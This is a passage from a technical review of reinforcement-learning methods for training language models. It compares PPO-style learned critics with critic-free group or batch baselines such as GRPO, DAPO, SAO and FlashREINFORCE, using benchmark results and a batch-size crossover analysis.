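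Pretraining the critic took more than a brief warm-up. After 100 steps of policy training, the AIME score was 20.6% with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. During pretraining, the critic's loss dropped quickly at first, as its predictions moved into the right range, and then more slowly. The researchers think the critic was learning which tokens helped during the slow stage.

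The results with the policy's λ at 0.95 support that interpretation. At that setting, an early token's advantage depends almost entirely on changes in the critic's predictions, so an uninformative critic would have given most of the response a useless signal. Instead, the model scored 12 points higher than with λ at 1.

Yuan and colleagues also argue that separate lambdas add no bias to the policy gradient. Their derivation shows this only for the prediction that PPO subtracts as a baseline. Errors in the later predictions, which PPO uses for bootstrapping, can still bias the gradient.

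### VAPO's length-adaptive lambda

The best λ for a 100-token response is unlikely to be the best for one of 10,000 tokens. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, therefore made the policy's λ depend on the response length L:

λ = 1 − 1 / (α · L)

VAPO sets α to 0.05, which makes λ 0.8 for 100 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.996 for 5,000. At any length, a token 5% of the way back from the end receives about 37% of the final reward. In a 5,000-token response, that token is 250 positions from the end and would receive about 0.0003% with a fixed λ of 0.95. But the first token still receives only about two billionths of the reward, so VAPO relies on the critic for most of a long response.

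VAPO also uses VC-PPO's two changes, and from DAPO it takes the higher clipping limit and the loss that averages over all tokens. It samples 16 responses to each prompt and adds a supervised loss on the correct ones. The team trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and removed one component at a time:

| | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate lambdas | 33 |
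| VAPO without length-adaptive λ | 45 |
| VAPO without the higher clipping limit | 46 |
| VAPO without the token-averaged loss | 53 |
| VAPO without the supervised loss | 54 |
| VAPO without several responses per prompt | 55 |
| Full VAPO | 60 |

The three changes to the critic and its lambdas had the largest effects. VAPO was stable, scoring 60 to 61 in each of three runs. It reached DAPO's score of 50 in 60% of the steps DAPO took.

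The 10-point lead over DAPO is weaker evidence for the critic. The VAPO team compared its result with DAPO's published score instead of rerunning DAPO. VAPO also adds a supervised loss on correct responses, which DAPO lacks, and scored 54 without that loss. The critic and any other differences between the two recipes therefore account for about 4 points.

### Can PPO work without credit assignment?

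*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler recipe. It started the critic from the base language model with a random value head, which avoids the reward model's bias, and set λ to 1 throughout, which avoids the decay. Each batch had 64 responses to each of 128 prompts. The critic made 12 updates per batch and the policy made only one, so clipping had no effect on the policy.

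Open-Reasoner-Zero's 32-billion-parameter model outperformed DeepSeek's R1-Zero version of the same base model on AIME 2024, MATH500 and a set of graduate-level science questions, with a tenth as many training steps. The two teams used different training data, so the algorithm may not explain the difference. *VAPO* describes Open-Reasoner-Zero's performance as only comparable to that of GRPO and DAPO. But the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) cites Logic-RL, in which PPO with λ = 1 clearly outperformed GRPO.

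With λ at 1, the critic serves only as a baseline. It could predict the same chance of success at every token of a response and still be a good baseline, much like a group average. Open-Reasoner-Zero therefore shows that PPO can train long reasoning without a critic whose predictions reflect which steps helped, though it doesn't show whether its own critic's predictions did.

The VinePPO experiments provide more direct evidence. Their critic ranked next steps at close to chance but still explained 70% to 90% of the variation in final rewards, which would normally suggest that it was well trained. A critic can do well on this measure by separating easy problems from hard ones, even if it can't distinguish good steps from bad ones.

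Kazemnejad and colleagues also checked the critic's predictions against the success rates of 256 new continuations from each point. At best, about 65% of the predictions were within 0.05 of the measured rate, compared with 70% to 90% for VinePPO's nine sampled continuations. The critic became less accurate later in a response, while the sampled estimates became more accurate. The researchers suggest that the critic had memorized typical openings and could not generalize to the more varied text that followed. These responses had at most 1,024 tokens, so critics can fail at credit assignment well before responses become extremely long.

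VinePPO beat GRPO and RLOO runs that had also been tuned, so its lead wasn't only over weak alternatives. Together with Open-Reasoner-Zero's success, this suggests that a standard critic can be an adequate baseline and still miss most of the benefit of judging individual steps.

### Value flattening

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found the same weakness in a newer model and named it value flattening. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with PPO and estimated the true chance of success at points along its responses, using at least 128 continuations from each point. The chance often changed sharply from one point to the next, but the critic's predictions stayed nearly flat and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. They also trained critics on FrozenLake, a simple maze game, and found that larger mazes made the predictions flatter.

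They propose two causes. The first comes from training every token of a response toward the same final reward R. If vₜ is the prediction at token t and v̄ is the average prediction over the response, the critic's loss splits into two parts:

average of (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + average of (vₜ − v̄)²

The second part is the variance of the predictions within the response, so the loss penalizes any variation. For example, predictions of 0.3 and 0.7 give a loss of 0.29 whether the reward is 0 or 1, while two predictions of 0.5 give 0.25. With unlimited data this penalty would not matter, but the critic usually trains on only one outcome for each long passage, so it can easily learn to predict the same value throughout.

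The second proposed cause is that neighboring points in a response share nearly all their text and produce similar gradients, so training on thousands of them mostly repeats the same update.

Li and colleagues' method, SP³O, trains the critic at only three points in each response, located 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, with a fourth at 95% for long responses. The critic still makes predictions for every token. Compared with PPO's critic, its error in tracking changes within a response was 36%, 11% and 21% lower at the three points. The policy improved too:

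| | 4B, mathematics | 4B, other reasoning | 8B, mathematics | 8B, other reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 37.6 | 52.0 | 48.5 | 64.4 |
| GRPO | 39.3 | 56.4 | 47.9 | 64.9 |
| SP³O | 45.6 | 59.3 | 50.5 | 66.4 |

The critic-free method in this comparison is GRPO, not a stronger version such as DAPO. SP³O's lead over GRPO in mathematics also shrank from 6 points to under 3 with the larger model.

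It is less certain why the gains occurred than that they did. Using three randomly chosen points per response gave a score of 36.6 in mathematics, slightly worse than ordinary PPO. Random points in a response of several thousand tokens are usually far apart, so they should also have reduced both the variance penalty and the repetition. Covering the end of the response also seems to matter, since removing the fourth point lowered the score from 45.6 to 44.1 and made the model repeat itself far more often.

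### Bounded predictions and raw advantages

In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) changed PPO one part at a time to find what made training unstable. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 solvable problems, reusing the stability test for DPPO, a method they had helped develop. Ordinary PPO collapsed even with λ at 1. Replacing its clipping with DPPO's limit on probability changes made training stable, but lowering λ to 0.99 made it unstable again because errors in the critic's predictions then reached the policy.

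They found two further problems in the critic and the way PPO used it. A standard value head can output any number, and theirs predicted values far outside the range from 0 to 1 that the rewards allowed. Their method, BPCO, passes the head's output z through a function that keeps it in range:

V = 1/2 + arctan(z) / π

An output of 0 becomes 0.5 and an output of 10 becomes about 0.97. With this limit, training at λ = 0.99 was stable.

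The other problem was advantage normalization, which divides the advantages in each batch by their standard deviation. As the policy approaches perfect accuracy, its advantages should shrink so that the policy stops changing. But if their standard deviation falls to 0.01, normalization makes them 100 times as large, which mostly amplifies noise. Removing normalization reduced overfitting in the small test but helped only modestly on a larger dataset.

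This seems to conflict with Xu and colleagues' programming experiments, where adding normalization raised PPO's score by 20 points. They rewarded a correct program with 10 instead of 1, so the raw advantages may have been too large. Their model was also far from solving every problem, so its advantages had not yet become small.

BPCO trains the critic on final rewards, as VC-PPO does, and adapts the policy's λ to the response length, with α set to 0.4. The final reward's weight at the first token is then about 8% at any length, compared with two billionths in VAPO, so BPCO depends much less on the critic's predictions at later tokens.

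Qi and colleagues compared BPCO with Dr. GRPO, the variant that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. Both methods used DPPO's limit and the same total number of responses. Dr. GRPO sampled 16 responses to each prompt, while BPCO sampled one response to each of 16 times as many prompts. This is the most closely matched test of a repaired critic against a group average:

- On about 40,000 mathematics problems with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, BPCO did better in both training and testing.
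- With two mixture-of-experts models of 30 billion parameters, it did better on one and about equally well on the other.
- On open-ended tasks, where another language model graded responses against a rubric, BPCO learned faster but Dr. GRPO eventually caught up.

The comparison doesn't count the compute and memory that the critic needs. At equal cost, Dr. GRPO could have trained on more responses.

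The researchers also tested a critic with VC-PPO's separate lambdas and VAPO's length-adaptive λ, but without bounded predictions or raw advantages. One of the 30-billion-parameter models trained with this critic stopped improving on AIME 2025 after the first 100 steps, so these fixes from 2025 were evidently not always enough.

### Showing the critic the answer

Another fix is to give the critic information that the policy doesn't receive. Wei and colleagues gave it reference answers, so it only had to estimate whether a partial solution was heading toward a known answer.

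Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, tested such privileged critics with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They compared them with an ordinary critic and with GRPO's group average, using the same policy settings and λ = 1:

| Task | Extra information for the critic | Ordinary critic against group average | Privileged critic against group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym, a set of generated puzzles | Correct answer | Better | Better |
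| CodeIO, predicting a program's input or output | Three other responses and their rewards | Slightly worse | Better |
| Sudoku, filling in one cell per turn | Solved grid | Much worse | Better |

The benefit was largest on Sudoku. An ordinary critic judging a half-filled grid has to determine whether it can still be completed, which means solving much of the puzzle itself. The CodeIO result may be more widely useful, because other responses are available even for tasks without a reference answer.

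The group averages came from only four or eight responses, and each result came from two or three runs. Venkatraman and colleagues argue that larger groups would not help the group average much more than they would help a critic. They didn't match total compute, and the critic needed its own processors.

BPCO's tests show that the benefit isn't guaranteed. On the 40,000 math problems, giving the critic the reference answer sped up learning and improved AIME scores. On the 1,460-problem set, test accuracy rose faster but began to fall sooner. Showing the critic the grading rubric made its predictions more accurate without improving the policy.

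Venkatraman and colleagues' second method, TETHER, protects the policy from a poor critic by mixing the two baselines:

baseline = (1 − ρ) · average reward of the other responses + ρ · critic's prediction

Training starts with ρ at 0, which ignores the critic. After each batch, the method estimates which value of ρ would have predicted the rewards best and moves ρ toward it for the next batch. TETHER did better than an ordinary critic on all four tasks tested. It beat the group average on Reasoning Gym and formal mathematics proofs, tied with it on CodeIO and still did worse on Sudoku.

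Another experiment suggests that many earlier tests of λ missed the most useful values. On Reasoning Gym, lowering the policy's λ from 1 to 0.999888 significantly improved training with both kinds of critic. At that value, 40% of the final reward still reaches a token 8,192 tokens earlier. According to Venkatraman and colleagues, DeepSeek's published comparison for long reasoning tested only 0.95 and 1.

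### Gains measured against PPO

The remaining repairs provide weaker evidence that a critic is worth having, because their reported gains are over other versions of PPO. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) studied responses that reach the length limit before they finish. Developers often leave these truncated responses out of training because their rewards are unreliable. In PPO, leaving them out of the critic's training as well can backfire.

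Suppose a policy finishes one response in ten, and every finished response is correct. Its average reward is 0.1, but a critic trained only on finished responses predicts 1. The finished responses then have an advantage of zero, so training doesn't encourage the policy to finish more often. In one of the researchers' programming runs, the reward for finished responses rose while the share of truncated responses approached 100%. EasyPPO therefore leaves truncated responses out of the policy's updates but still trains the critic on them.

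EasyPPO also divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its rewards, which reduces the influence of prompts whose rewards vary widely. These prompts produce large gradients even when the critic correctly predicts their average reward, because individual rewards are far from that average. It also splits each batch into four critic updates and limits the size of each gradient, so an extreme response affects fewer other responses.

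With 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 models, EasyPPO's best test scores were higher than those of ordinary PPO on all three tasks:

| Task | Gain over PPO | Gain over the next-best PPO variant |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCS, programming problems with graded scores | 1.92 points | 0.91 points |
| AIME 2024 | 1.46 points | 1.46 points |
| Search-R1, questions that need web searches | 3.74 points | 0.89 points |

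The improvement in stability is more convincing than these small gains. Every other PPO variant, including VAPO without its supervised loss, collapsed on at least one task, while EasyPPO never did. In a repeat test on FrontierCS with three runs of each method, the strongest alternative collapsed twice and EasyPPO did not collapse.

Zhou and colleagues did not include GRPO in their comparison, although EasyPPO already samples 16 or 32 responses to each prompt to estimate how much rewards vary. GRPO could have used the same responses without a critic, so the results don't show that EasyPPO's critic was worth the extra compute.

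Asymmetric PPO, which uses two small critics, addresses that problem more directly. The critics train on different responses, so they make different errors, which can partly cancel. Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that the method improved on standard PPO, which shows that a critic can be much smaller than the policy, but they didn't show that it beats a group average.

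## Do long agent tasks bring the value head back?

In each turn, an agent writes a command, a program runs it, and the agent reads the text it returns before writing the next command. A software engineering run can last hundreds of turns and end in a single pass or fail. Group averages are awkward for such runs, so in 2026 several teams went back to a critic or looked for another baseline that needs only one run per task.

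### Why groups suit agents badly

GRPO can't calculate an advantage until every run in a group has finished. Suppose eight runs of one task start together, seven finish within 10 minutes and the last takes an hour. An asynchronous system keeps updating the policy on other tasks in the meantime. If it makes an update every 5 minutes, the seven short runs are at least 10 updates out of date by the time GRPO can use them.

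Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Li2SAO*, measured the cost of waiting with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on eight GPUs. Each method trained for 500 steps on 128 runs per step. GRPO sampled eight runs per problem, while a method with a critic sampled one:

| | Mathematics in text | Mathematics with Python |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, four GPUs for sampling | 51.5 hours | 48.7 hours |
| GRPO, six GPUs for sampling | 36.4 hours | 39.6 hours |
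| Single runs with a critic, four GPUs for sampling | 31.8 hours | 35.5 hours |

The single-run method finished first even though it also had to train a critic. GRPO's responses grew the longest, which may explain some of the difference on text-only problems, and its samples were the most out of date. Another method used a critic throughout training but switched from groups to single runs partway through. Its samples became much fresher after the switch because it had dropped the groups.

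Very long runs cause a different problem because they can outgrow the model's context window (the amount of text it can read at once). The agent can then replace the earlier text with a summary and continue, which developers call context compaction. This splits the run into pieces, and each piece after the first starts from a summary the agent wrote. One attempt may have two pieces and another five, and the third piece of one attempt has no counterpart that started from the same text. A developer can still give every piece the advantage of its whole run, but attempts with more pieces then count for more, and good and bad pieces of the same run get equal credit. A critic can instead evaluate each piece from its own starting text.

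Sometimes a group is simply unavailable. An agent that learns from real users can't ask each of them to repeat a conversation eight times.

### Z.ai's change of method

Z.ai made its training more asynchronous before it brought back the critic. *GLM-5* (2026), its report on the earlier model, describes a system that separates generation from training to keep more GPUs busy. GLM-5.2 then extended the context window from 200,000 tokens to 1 million, and Z.ai trained it on long tasks such as deep research and complex debugging. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, the team switched from GRPO to PPO because it needed to split these long attempts into pieces.

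GLM-5.2 scored higher than GLM-5.1, a model of the same size, on two benchmarks. Z.ai's project page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, reports 81.0 for GLM-5.2 and 62.0 for GLM-5.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work in a computer terminal, and 62.1 and 58.4 on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro. But Z.ai also changed the context length and parts of the architecture, so we can't tell from these scores how much the critic helped. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai applied the same recipe to more varied tasks for its next model.

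### How SAO trains its critic

The method behind GLM-5.2 is single-rollout asynchronous optimization (SAO), which Hou and colleagues published in July 2026. It samples one run per task and trains on it as soon as it finishes. Without a group average to fall back on, a bad critic does more damage, so most of SAO's changes concern the critic:

- The critic gets two updates for every policy update, to help it keep up with the changing policy.
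- Its attention layers stay frozen, because they produced most of the very large gradients that made critic training unstable.
- It pretrains on much more data before the policy starts to learn.
- GAE skips the text that the environment returns.

For the last token of a turn, the one-step error becomes

δ = r + γ · V(start of the next turn) − V(last token of this turn)

If a command produces a 3,000-token error log, ordinary GAE would step through every token, even though the policy didn't write any of them, and the critic would have to predict a value at each one. SAO skips the log and goes straight to the agent's next token. Hou and colleagues say this filters out the randomness of the environment's feedback, but it can't remove all of it. If a flaky test passes, the critic's prediction at the start of the next turn will still rise. Bai and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their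 analysis of the method.

SAO also relies less on the critic's later predictions than VAPO does. It uses VAPO's length-adaptive λ but sets α to 1.5 instead of 0.05, so about half of the final reward reaches the first token.

### How much of SAO's gain comes from masking?

Hou and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to solve mathematics problems with Python. GRPO and SAO both used 128 runs per batch, but GRPO's came from 16 problems and SAO's from 128. They also tested GRPO with SAO's two-sided masking, which discards tokens whose probability has changed too much since sampling:

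| | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | HMMT | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80.4 | 53.3 | 75.2 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 84.2 | 54.8 | 76.0 | 55.8 |
| GRPO with SAO's masking | 93.5 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 70.0 |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 | 88.3 | 74.0 |
| Share of SAO's lead over GRPO that masking closes | 71% | 80% | 65% | 78% |

On AIME 2025, masking adds 9.3 points to GRPO and the rest of SAO adds another 3.8, so most of the gain doesn't require a critic. The scores for ordinary GRPO come from just before its training collapsed, so much of masking's benefit is that it lets training continue. SAO and GRPO with masking scored about the same until step 400, when SAO pulled ahead.

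However, the split depends on the order in which the changes are added, so there is no single correct measure of what each contributes. Plain VAPO, which has a critic but no masking, collapsed even sooner than GRPO, after about 90 steps, but still scored 91.3 on AIME 2025, 7.1 points above GRPO. Adding masking and SAO's other changes to VAPO gains only 6.0 more points. Both the critic and masking seem to help.

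On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the starting model solved 23.0%, the model trained using GRPO with masking solved 27.0%, and the model trained using SAO solved 29.8%. Hou and colleagues did not test GRPO without masking on this benchmark, so the 4.0-point gain from GRPO with masking combines the effects of masking and reinforcement learning. SAO's further gain of 2.8 points amounts to 14 problems. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so this is weak evidence that SAO is better than GRPO with masking at software engineering.

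Even the remaining gain isn't all due to the critic, because SAO also trains on fresher runs and on eight times as many problems per batch. Hou and colleagues report that a version of SAO "w/ DIS only" (DIS is their name for the masking) scored 94.2 on AIME 2025. If this version used single runs with an ordinary critic, that combination added only 0.7 points to GRPO with masking, and the improvements to the critic added another 3.1.

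Removing those improvements one at a time gave uneven results:

| | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| One critic update per policy update | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| No frozen attention layers | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| Running mean instead of a critic | 79.8 | 55.3 |

Freezing the attention layers was worth 6.7 points on one benchmark and 0.3 on the other, so the size of its benefit is uncertain.

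The running-mean baseline, which averages the last eight rewards for the same problem, did far worse than SAO and scored below the starting model on AIME 2025. Each visit to a problem produces only one run, so the eight rewards come from eight separate visits, and the policy may have changed a lot since the oldest. This is good evidence against that baseline, but there are other ways to train without a critic.

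A slow-moving average also worked poorly when the goal changed during training. In a simulated writing task, Hou and colleagues rewarded one style, then a second, then a third. They compared SAO with a baseline that averaged the last 128 rewards from all prompts. SAO recovered faster after each switch and reached higher rewards. Its critic adjusted to the new style while the average still reflected the old one.

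### SAO without a pretrained critic

Z.ai has not released SAO's pretrained critic. Bai and colleagues, at the Chinese company JD.com, therefore built a light version called LiSAO, whose critic starts from the policy's weights and gets only 10 steps of warm-up. They compared it with GRPO on the AIME problems from 2024, 2025 and 2026, averaging over 16 answers to each problem:

| | Mathematics in text | Mathematics with Python |
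|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.8 | 15.4 |
| GRPO | 63.6 | 61.8 |
| LiSAO | 61.9 | 63.2 |
| Li2SAO | 67.0 | 64.6 |

GRPO did better on text-only reasoning and LiSAO did better with tools, as one would expect if critics help most over many turns. But the final gaps are under 2 points, and GRPO's lead on reasoning had shrunk from 11.1 points at step 200, so a longer run might have reversed it. The GRPO runs also lacked SAO's masking, so the comparison doesn't isolate the critic's effect.

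LiSAO started slowly on both tasks. After its warm-up, the critic's predictions were much worse than always guessing the average return, and they took another 20 to 26 steps to match that guess. Bai and colleagues attribute LiSAO's early deficit to the critic's poor early predictions. That explanation fits the tool-use task, where LiSAO was behind from the start, better than the text-only task, where it fell behind only after about step 50, when the critic was already better than guessing the average.

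Their solution, Li2SAO, uses a group average until the critic is accurate enough. At first it samples eight runs per problem and updates the policy with GRPO's advantages, while the critic learns to predict each reward minus the group average. If two of the eight runs succeed, their targets are 0.75 and the other six runs' targets are −0.25. Because the average is subtracted, the critic can't reduce its loss just by learning which problems are easy. An extra loss trains it to rank successful runs above failed ones. Once the critic's predictions pass two accuracy tests for 10 steps in a row, training switches permanently to single runs and GAE. The switch happened at step 142 for text-only problems and step 137 with Python.

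Li2SAO beat GRPO by 3.4 points on text-only problems and by 2.8 points with Python, and it took less time than LiSAO. So a group average and a critic can be useful at different stages of the same training run.

The differences were smaller in software engineering. Bai and colleagues trained two 30-billion-parameter models and tested them on SWE-bench Verified:

| | General model | Coding model |
|---|---|---|
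| Starting model | 21.6% | 49.2% |
| GRPO | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| DAPO | 24.2% | 53.0% |
| GSPO | 25.8% | 53.6% |
| LiSAO | 25.4% | 53.2% |
| Li2SAO | 27.2% | 54.2% |

LiSAO solved four more problems than GRPO with one model and two more with the other. It did slightly worse than GSPO, which has no critic. Li2SAO did best with both models, but it solved only seven and three more problems than GSPO. These tasks are among the longest in any of the comparisons, with up to 300 turns, and the results provide little evidence that a critic makes a large difference.

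### Household chores and online shopping

PPO's advantage over GRPO was much clearer in two simulated environments. Liang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SAPO*, trained agents on WebShop and on ALFWorld, where an agent does household chores by typing commands. They gave each method the same number of parallel environments and ran it three times. These were the average success rates:

| | GRPO | PPO | SAPO |
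|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5B | 72.8% | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| ALFWorld, 7B | 77.6% | 95.8% | 96.1% |
| ALFWorld, 14B | 83.8% | 97.9% | 98.7% |
| WebShop, 1.5B | 56.8% | 65.6% | 66.0% |
| WebShop, 7B | 66.1% | 82.3% | 83.6% |
| WebShop, 14B | 77.2% | 84.8% | 84.4% |

PPO beat GRPO by 8 to 20 points. Both methods clip, so clipping probably doesn't explain the gap. But other critic-free methods came much closer to PPO. GraphGPO, which assigns credit to individual steps within a run, scored 95.3% on ALFWorld with the 7-billion-parameter model. With the smallest model, it beat PPO on WebShop by 13 points. Assigning credit to individual steps seems to matter a lot in these environments, and a critic is only one way to do it.

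SAPO tests whether the critic has to be a second model. It reserves two vocabulary entries that the policy can never output and uses the difference between their raw scores as the value prediction, so one network produces both the actions and the values. SAPO matched PPO's success rates while cutting peak memory by 15% to 36% and time per training step on ALFWorld by about 23%.

When the policy and value head share a network, learning to predict values can disturb the policy. Successful runs earned a reward of 10, so Liang and colleagues divided the value targets by the reward scale to keep the predictions small. Without this scaling, the smallest model's success rate on ALFWorld fell from 94.6% to 80.5%.

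SAPO and its PPO baseline calculate one advantage for each turn and give it to every token in that turn. Turn-PPO (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also estimates advantages by turn. Hou and colleagues found that this worked less well than token-level values for mathematics with Python. After 400 steps, SAO scored 89.8 on AIME 2025 with token-level values, compared with 85.8 and 87.3 for its two turn-level versions. The best choice may depend on how much happens within a turn. An ALFWorld turn ends in one simple command, while a mathematics turn can contain a long chain of reasoning with both good and bad steps.

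### Single runs without a critic

If the main problem with groups is the waiting, a developer could drop both the group and the critic. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, did this at NVIDIA. Their baseline is the average reward of the whole batch, which usually contains one run from each of 128 different tasks:

advantage = reward − average reward in the batch

Subtracting the batch's average reward ignores the difficulty of each task. If half the batch succeeds, a failure gets an advantage of −0.5 whether the task was trivial or nearly impossible. That adds noise, but the batch covers more tasks than it would with groups of runs on the same task, and no run has to wait for another to finish.

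The batch average works only if the loss weights long and short runs correctly. Suppose one run succeeds in 100 tokens and another fails after 1,000, so their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. If the loss averages over all 1,100 tokens, as in DAPO, the failure has ten times the weight of the success. FlashREINFORCE averages within each run first, which gives the two runs equal weight. When Hu and colleagues switched to the token average in training a tool-using model, its responses grew from about 2,600 to 3,900 tokens within roughly 150 updates, and 45% of the responses hit the length limit.

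FlashREINFORCE has no PPO-style clipping either. It weights each token by its probability ratio and discards a whole run if the policy's token probabilities have changed too much, on average, since sampling. Training stayed stable through 2,160 updates with this rule, but collapsed by update 1,237 when the same test was used to discard individual tokens instead. Hou and colleagues also masked individual tokens, using a different test and model, but their training lasted only about 1,000 steps, which may have been too short to reveal a similar problem.

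In the most closely matched experiment, Hu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with either 128 problems and one response each, or 32 problems and four responses each. Only the sampling and the baseline differed. Over 30 evaluations on AIME problems, the single-response version, which used the batch average as its baseline, scored 0.43 points higher, less than the usual change from one evaluation to the next. Without a critic, single responses can evidently match groups, at least on mathematics.

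FlashREINFORCE also did well on agent tasks. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it succeeded on 98.3% of ALFWorld tasks in familiar rooms and 96.5% in new ones, about as good as the 95.8% Liang and colleagues got with PPO and the same model, although the two teams used different training setups. On mathematics with Python, FlashREINFORCE scored 37.0 and GRPO 30.3, partly because the GRPO model stopped using Python within about 200 steps. With a 30-billion-parameter model, FlashREINFORCE scored 67.1 and GRPO 60.3. In both comparisons, GRPO lacked FlashREINFORCE's loss and its test for stale runs, so the batch average may not explain FlashREINFORCE's higher scores.

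Hu and colleagues did not train SAO or any other method with a critic to compare with FlashREINFORCE. They acknowledge that a learned value model could do better on some tasks with many turns, because FlashREINFORCE gives every token in a run the same advantage.

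## How do batch size, task length and compute decide the choice?

Most experiments that compare a critic with a group average use a single batch size. Wei and colleagues point out that SAO was trained on 128 rollouts per update and VAPO on 512. Averaging over more rollouts reduces random noise in the gradient, but it can't correct the critic's systematic errors. A critic that helps at 128 rollouts might therefore be useless or even harmful at 4,096.

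*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei et al., November 2026) tests this with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO and GRPO trained on the same number of rollouts per update and used the same policy objective, which replaces PPO's clipping with two-sided masking at limits of 0.5 and 5. Because both methods had the same limit on policy change, the comparison mainly measures the effect of the critic and does not test clipping. PPO sampled one rollout per prompt and GRPO up to 16, so PPO also trained on more prompts.

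### Alignment and noise

Popular optimizers such as AdamW largely ignore the length of the gradient, so Wei and colleagues compare directions. Their measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Two numbers describe each method:

- The alignment c is the cosine similarity between the true policy gradient and the method's average estimate. It shows how well the method would do with unlimited rollouts.
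- The noise scale v is the variance of the estimate from a single rollout, divided by the squared length of the average estimate.

For a batch of B rollouts, the expected similarity to the true gradient is roughly

c / √(1 + v/B)

The square root comes from Pythagoras's theorem. If the average estimate has length 1, random noise adds v/B to the squared length of a batch's gradient, so its length is about √(1 + v/B). The noise averages to zero, so the part of the gradient that points along the true gradient still has length c on average. Quadrupling the batch roughly doubles the similarity when B is much smaller than v, but more rollouts hardly help once B is much larger than v, because the similarity is already close to c.

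The noise scale comes from earlier work on supervised learning. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) used it to predict the largest batch worth using, and the predictions had the right order of magnitude for tasks where that limit ranged from 20 examples to over 10 million. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) argues that this use depends on strong assumptions. In *Critical Batch Size for LLM Policy Optimization*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues found that most of the noise in GRPO comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. The batch size that matters is then the total number of rollouts, which is how Wei and colleagues count it.

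A good critic lowers v. Bootstrapping from an inaccurate critic also lowers c, and a larger batch can't restore it. Subtracting a group average slightly shortens the average gradient without changing its direction, so Dr. GRPO has a c of 1. Standard GRPO can fall below 1 because dividing by the standard deviation changes each prompt's weight.

If PPO has both the lower alignment and a sufficiently lower noise scale, it starts ahead and GRPO overtakes it at a batch size of

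B* = (c_PPO² · v_GRPO − c_GRPO² · v_PPO) / (c_GRPO² − c_PPO²)

Suppose PPO has a c of 0.80 and a v of 500, while GRPO has a c of 0.95 and a v of 2,000. These numbers are invented. The crossover is then at (0.64 × 2,000 − 0.9025 × 500) / (0.9025 − 0.64), or about 3,160 rollouts:

| Rollouts per batch | PPO's similarity to the true gradient | GRPO's similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 512 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
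| 2,048 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 3,160 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 8,192 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 32,768 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

At very small batch sizes, GRPO would need about 2.8 times as many rollouts as PPO to get an equally good gradient. PPO has almost reached its ceiling of 0.80 at a batch size of 32,768, but GRPO passes 0.80 at a much smaller batch size.

Under the formula, if a longer task made both noise scales ten times as large, the crossover would also rise tenfold, to about 31,600. Relying less on the critic's later predictions would also raise the crossover. If that increased PPO's c to 0.90 and its v to 1,000, the crossover would be about 7,760.

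### Longer tasks delay the crossover

The control experiments used small networks and two simulated tasks: Pendulum, in which a motor swings up a pole, and HalfCheetah, the running robot. Episodes lasted 5, 25 or 200 actions, with a single reward at the end. Wei and colleagues controlled PPO's bootstrapping with VAPO's length-adaptive λ. At α = 0.1 (heavy bootstrapping) almost none of the final reward reaches the first action of a long episode, and at α = 1.5 (light bootstrapping) about half of it does. GRPO, here without division by the standard deviation, caught up at these batch sizes:

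| | 5 actions | 25 actions | 200 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, heavy bootstrapping | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 256 | GRPO ahead from 65,536 |
| Pendulum, light bootstrapping | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | Tied at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, heavy bootstrapping | GRPO ahead from 16 | GRPO ahead from 4,096 | Tied from 256 |
| HalfCheetah, light bootstrapping | GRPO ahead from 16 | PPO still ahead at 16,384 | PPO still ahead at 65,536 |

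Longer episodes and lighter bootstrapping usually moved the crossover to larger batches. The exception is HalfCheetah at 200 actions, where heavily bootstrapped PPO lost its lead at a small batch size.

To check the explanation, the researchers froze policies at various points in training and estimated each policy's true gradient from about two million episodes. The formula closely predicted the measured similarities, with a median error of 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. From update 500 on, every version of PPO had lower alignment than GRPO in HalfCheetah, and PPO had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons, so a critic usually reduced the noise.

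GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah and from 13 to 533 in Pendulum as episodes grew from 5 actions to 200. These are 28-fold and 41-fold increases for episodes 40 times as long, close to the proportional growth that the theory allows as a worst case.

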